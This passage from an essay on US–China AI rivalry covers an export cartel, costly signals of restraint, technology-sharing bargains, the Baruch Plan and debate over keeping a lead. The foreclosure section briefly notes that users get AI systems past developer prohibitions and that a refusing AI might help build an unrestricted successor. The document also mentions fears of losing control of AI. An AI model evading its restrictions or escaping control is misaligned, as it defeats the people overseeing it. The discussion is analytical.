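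Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. It argues that the speed of AI research is less of an obstacle than people suppose, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. Companies have also published many of their testing methods, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing military secrets. The argument about speed is plausible for rules on how armed forces use AI, but much less so for a limit on developing more powerful systems, which companies can release every few months.

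### The proposal for an AI cartel

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a way out of the dead zone. They would try to make military AI easier to recognise rather than limit AI. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree that AI in weapons must carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or keep records of its decisions that people can understand. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The cartel would be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

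They argue that the leaders would gain from this because visible weapons deter rivals better than hidden ones and keep later limits possible. Companies might join to keep selling to governments. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

According to the volume's editors, the idea turns a technically intractable problem into a political one. That seems too generous, because a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners are honest. A state planning a surprise would leave out the watermark and present the system as civilian. Other cartel members would have to audit civilian AI to find it, and would face the same conflict between detection and secrecy that the cartel was meant to avoid.

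The historical precedent is also weaker than it looks. Vaynman and Volpe cite the silos that made military missiles look different from space rockets, but armies built silos to protect the missiles, not to help inspectors. With AI, militaries often have the opposite incentive, since adapting a commercial model is cheaper than maintaining a separate one. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts in general that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that objection applies here too.

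Countries outside the cartel would have their own objections. Trager made a related proposal to let a few states develop autonomous weapons and have them help stop the weapons' spread. He accepted that other states might find this threatening and suggested offering them security guarantees. Without a benefit like that, excluded countries would have strong reason to build their own systems or use open-weight models.

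Vaynman and Volpe think a cartel could work if nobody could keep a secret lead for long, cheating could bring only a limited advantage, and the rules could not expose companies' important secrets. They also assume that being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its rivals. Someone who expects AGI to be decisive would reject that assumption and expect members to leave the cartel just when its rules began to matter.

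## How a leading state can reassure its rivals

A leading state can try to reassure its rivals without waiting for a treaty, so that they neither race recklessly nor attack before its lead becomes decisive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI let it do so easily. They use the term "trampling" for using AI to destroy a country's independence.

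The promise is narrow enough that the United States could still build the most capable AI, outgrow its rivals and defend its allies. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve America's interests, because a war with a near-equal would do America great harm even if it won. They cite the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

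### Why rivals would doubt the promise

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The first is the power shift problem, a form of the commitment problem: a leader may become so powerful that the promises it makes today no longer bind it. Suppose a government deposits assets worth 5% of its economy as a guarantee of good behaviour. If AI then makes the economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth 0.5% of it, and the government may not mind losing it.

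The type shift problem is that a government's aims may change. Chinese leaders might trust one American president but not the next, or expect the same president to become more ambitious once domination looked easy. Nobody has ever held that much power, so an official's past conduct is weak evidence of how they would use it.

Rivals may also distrust American companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A government's promise would therefore have to cover what companies build.

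### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make a promise as easily when it plans to break it as when it plans to keep it. A costly signal is meant either to reveal whether the government intends to keep its promise or to make breaking it against the government's interests. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the leading state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

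Tying hands means arranging to suffer consequences later for breaking a promise. A president could stake the country's reputation on a public promise that the United States would use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if America gained from breaking it, and a dominant state might no longer care about its reputation abroad.

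Congress could make a first strike harder by requiring a say beforehand, though the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI systems might fall outside this definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Existing law also lets presidents delay telling most of Congress about covert operations, sometimes indefinitely.

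A sunk cost is one that the leader pays at once and cannot recover, such as money for research into making AI follow its specification. An instalment cost is one that the leader cannot avoid paying later, such as the yearly cost of continuing that research. Developers want AI that follows its specification anyway, so a rival would learn little from either payment.

With a reducible cost, the leader pays up front but recovers the money if it keeps its promise. For example, the United States could house many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to capture them in the same attack, but it would have to strike two countries at once.

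### Why cheating has to cost more than it gains

Suppose a leading state is either aggressive, and would gain 50 by trampling its rival, or restrained, and would gain nothing. The rival can wait, or it can attack before the leader gets its decisive advantage. If it attacks, each side loses 10. If it waits and the leader tramples it, it loses 100. The rival will therefore attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is more than 10%. The table shows what an aggressive leader gets if the rival waits.

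| Signal | Leader cheats | Leader keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Tied hands, penalty of 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Tied hands, penalty of 60 | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk or instalment cost of 60 | −10 | −60 |
| Reducible cost of 60 | −10 | 0 |

A penalty of 20 is too small to deter an aggressive leader, which still gains 30 by cheating. With a penalty of 60, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its word, so the rival can wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces. A sunk cost of 60 doesn't deter cheating, because the leader has lost the 60 whatever it does and can still gain 50 by cheating.

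Incurring a sunk cost doesn't reveal good intentions either. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50. It would match any sacrifice a restrained leader was willing to make, and a sacrifice above 10 would suggest that the leader is aggressive.

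Even the penalty of 60 won't deter a later government that values domination at 80. A rival that sees more than a 10% chance of such a government taking power will attack despite the promise.

These figures assume that the leader is certain to get a decisive advantage, but real rivals would doubt this. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample China. The danger is 12.5%, slightly above the threshold for attack. Measures that cut the last figure to 30% would reduce the danger to 7.5%. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent a war between states that remain suspicious of each other, and it might only need to last until the rival catches up.

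### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee would make it impossible, or at least very hard, for the leader to dominate anyone. The United States could build AI that lacks the skills needed for domination, or that refuses to use them even when the US government asks. It could also build what the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would be simpler than an active shield, because it would only have to detect its location, not determine who started the war.

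Patell and Guest acknowledge serious technical problems. Users often get AI systems to do things the developers tried to forbid. A system that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that an army could use, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Developers could try to make the refusal permanent across generations of AI, but then they might be unable to correct a dangerous mistake. Rivals would also have to check that America had no secret AI without these limits.

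Another proposal is to punish a first strike automatically, for example with a switch that cuts the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. Any party could complain of a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite Russian and Chinese objections. But strong states imposed that penalty on a weaker one, and a dominant state might disable a switch meant to restrain it.

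Patell and Guest doubt that America would accept the more drastic of these measures today. Even milder ones can backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might suggest that such weapons are coming. Restraint also doesn't reassure a rival that mainly fears the leader will lose control of its AI, because that danger doesn't depend on the leader's intentions.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

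A leader can also give its rival a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a contest between a leader and a follower. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

The leader and the follower can make a deal in which the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

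In one example, each round of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The deal works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three ahead, it would rather stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway.

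The gap has to fall in a middle range like this only when ordinary AI progress is valuable enough that the follower would keep researching no matter how far behind it was. If ordinary progress is worth less, a distant follower stops researching even without a deal. If accidents are costly enough, the leader will share even with a distant follower to stop it from causing them. And if ordinary progress is extremely valuable, no gap is safe.

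Higher stakes can make the deal easier to sustain. In the example, the state that loses the race takes a loss of 4 in every later round. If that loss is only 1, the deal fails whatever the size of the gap, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to keep sharing.

Sharing the technology can work where paying the follower to stay out of the race fails. A leader that pays keeps pulling ahead until the follower can no longer threaten to re-enter the race, and then the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the money. Sharing keeps the follower close enough to punish a leader that cheats, which prevents this shift in power while the deal lasts.

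The problem returns with the final breakthrough, however, because the follower has agreed to lose the race and has no further move. The follower also can't attack in the model. A real follower might attack if it thought the breakthrough was near and would threaten its survival, so the leader would also need some credible form of restraint.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical example. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within about a decade insisted on these terms during the negotiations. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

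Alliances explain part of that record, and some countries that joined the treaty may never have wanted a bomb. Studies that Stafford and Trager cite suggest that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons, although one also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. The bargain was also easier than one over AI would be, because the leading states already had the bomb and so everyone knew what the others were giving up.

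### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up a weapon that nobody else had. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, and proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. It had four main terms:

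- The authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest.
- It would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy.
- Violators would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it.
- The controls would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when an adequate system was working.

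Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and discuss controls afterwards. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs. Soviet officials also expected Western countries to dominate the authority, objected to inspections as interference in their affairs, and refused to give up the veto.

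American behaviour during the talks didn't help. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and on 1 August President Truman signed a law that severely restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition blocked it in the Security Council, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

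The plan faced both obstacles that Patell and Guest describe. The American sacrifice was large, but it came last, so Moscow would have had to trust a future American government to make it. Until then, nothing in the plan would have left Washington worse off for delaying. Gromyko's proposal posed the same problem for the United States, which would have had to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

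The two sides also saw the gap between them differently. General Groves guessed that the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, which gave Washington little reason to improve its offer. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. In terms of Stafford and Trager's model, the leader thought it was too far ahead to need a better deal, and the follower thought it was close enough to catch up.

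Acheson disliked Baruch's additions to the plan, and the dispute over the veto made it easier for Moscow to refuse. But a better-designed plan might still have failed. Many historians think Stalin wanted a Soviet bomb whatever the terms. If they are right, reassurance alone could not have stopped the race, though it might have made the following years less tense.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

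In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller compares three ways to avert an attack on a country's AI programme.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Harden, hide and duplicate data centres | The leader pays in advance, and the attacker can choose the weakest point |
| Threaten | Promise to retaliate | The attacker may doubt the threat or expect to stay hidden |
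| Reassure | Share benefits and be open about AI projects | Reputations change slowly, and the leader can withdraw the benefits |

Protection deters a rival only if the rival loses something by attacking. If a successful cyberattack would gain the rival 100 times what it loses by trying, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%. Threatening to destroy the rival's AI programme in return may not be enough, because the rival might gladly lose its own weaker programme in order to destroy the leader's better one. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which the rival may find harder to believe. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing but depend on good behaviour.

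The three approaches can undermine one another. Sharing technology makes a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. The forces needed for retaliation can look like preparations for a first strike. A leading state can't fully protect its data centres if it leaves them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that threaten nobody, such as keeping spare capacity and getting better at identifying who carried out an attack.

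In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), colleagues at RAND, propose making the American AI industry resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they change. America would prepare to withstand whatever happened on the way to AGI and keep its later options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

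Michael Mazarr's plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also centres on resilience. He proposes dispersing and concealing AI facilities, strengthening cybersecurity, and training society to keep functioning when systems fail. He also proposes formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence about Chinese programmes, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

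Unlike promises, resilience works even if the rival doesn't believe the leading state. An attack that would achieve little is less tempting, and a country that could survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race. But American resilience doesn't protect China from an American breakthrough, so it does little to reduce the fear that would lead China to attack. The strategy would be more stabilising if both countries adopted it.

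### When reassurance backfires

Defences can also look like preparations for attack. Mueller thinks most measures that protect AI facilities add little offensive power, which is probably true of backup generators and spare data centres. It is less true of defences against AI-enabled weapons if they include missile interceptors, which can make a first strike look safer.

Protecting data centres creates another danger if rivals rely on being able to sabotage them, as the supporters of MAIM want. A government that moved its best AI underground might lead China to think it had one last chance to act. It would be safer to spread the work over several years and start before anyone thought superintelligence was close.

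Critics of restraint worry that it would reward a hostile rival. A government that gained a concession by threatening sabotage might threaten it again to get another. Patell and Guest recognise that once America could bind itself, adversaries might also press it to accept unreasonable commitments. Their narrow promise is fairly safe, because a government that doesn't want to trample anyone gives up little by making it. Sharing technology would be a much bigger reward, and the follower's army could use even the older discoveries.

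Secrecy may also be safer than openness. An open leader might reveal that the race is close, which in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues makes a decisive race more dangerous. Openness might also help thieves and terrorists. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the United States and China may both want the other's most capable AI to be secure against theft, just as each would rather the other had secure control of its nuclear weapons. They could then publish and test secure chip designs together without revealing how they train their models. This would reassure each country about theft, but not about what the other intends to do with its AI.

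### The case for keeping a lead

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies in democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. He expects those projects to run risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he thinks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises and criticises the essay.

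Anthropic had made a related case in May, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. The paper credits innovation and American export controls on chips for a substantial lead in computing power, and urges democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up.

Amodei's argument is convincing as a case against America stopping alone. In most of the game-theoretic models described earlier, caution does not benefit a player whose rival keeps racing. Bauschard accepts this too. But a lead of about three months would leave little time for caution. If a company delayed its work by a month each time it found a serious safety problem, the third delay would use up the lead, unless its Chinese rivals slowed down as well.

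The lead may also be hard to keep. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the U.S. lead shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. The gap might have closed even faster without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. The paper also disputes that the winner takes everything, noting that the most-used model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. That is good evidence against a lasting commercial monopoly, but weaker evidence about military power, because an army can't switch suppliers so easily.

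Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, since it could have the best model while China puts AI into more factories and vehicles. Like Fearon, he points out that drones also require factories and trained units. He accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that China would control it. That criticism seems unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities.

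His more serious objection is that an overwhelming American lead might provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* complains that Anthropic and Amodei treat their beliefs about China as beyond question and won't consider contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls because it competes with Chinese developers, which is a reason to examine its claims carefully but doesn't make them false.

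How well the United States can reassure China depends largely on how large a lead it wants. Mazarr's goal of not falling decisively behind requires far less than the ability to dominate China, and should frighten China less. The United States could also slow down while it was ahead. This would be a weak signal of good intentions, because the time already lost would not change its later incentives, but it would make the coming shift in power smaller.

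Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese limits that it could verify. Delivering the chips at regular intervals, as Mueller recommends for rewards, would give China a continuing reason to comply, and Washington could halt deliveries if China cheated. But China would keep the chips already delivered, so each delivery would also reduce the American lead and, with it, Washington's bargaining power.
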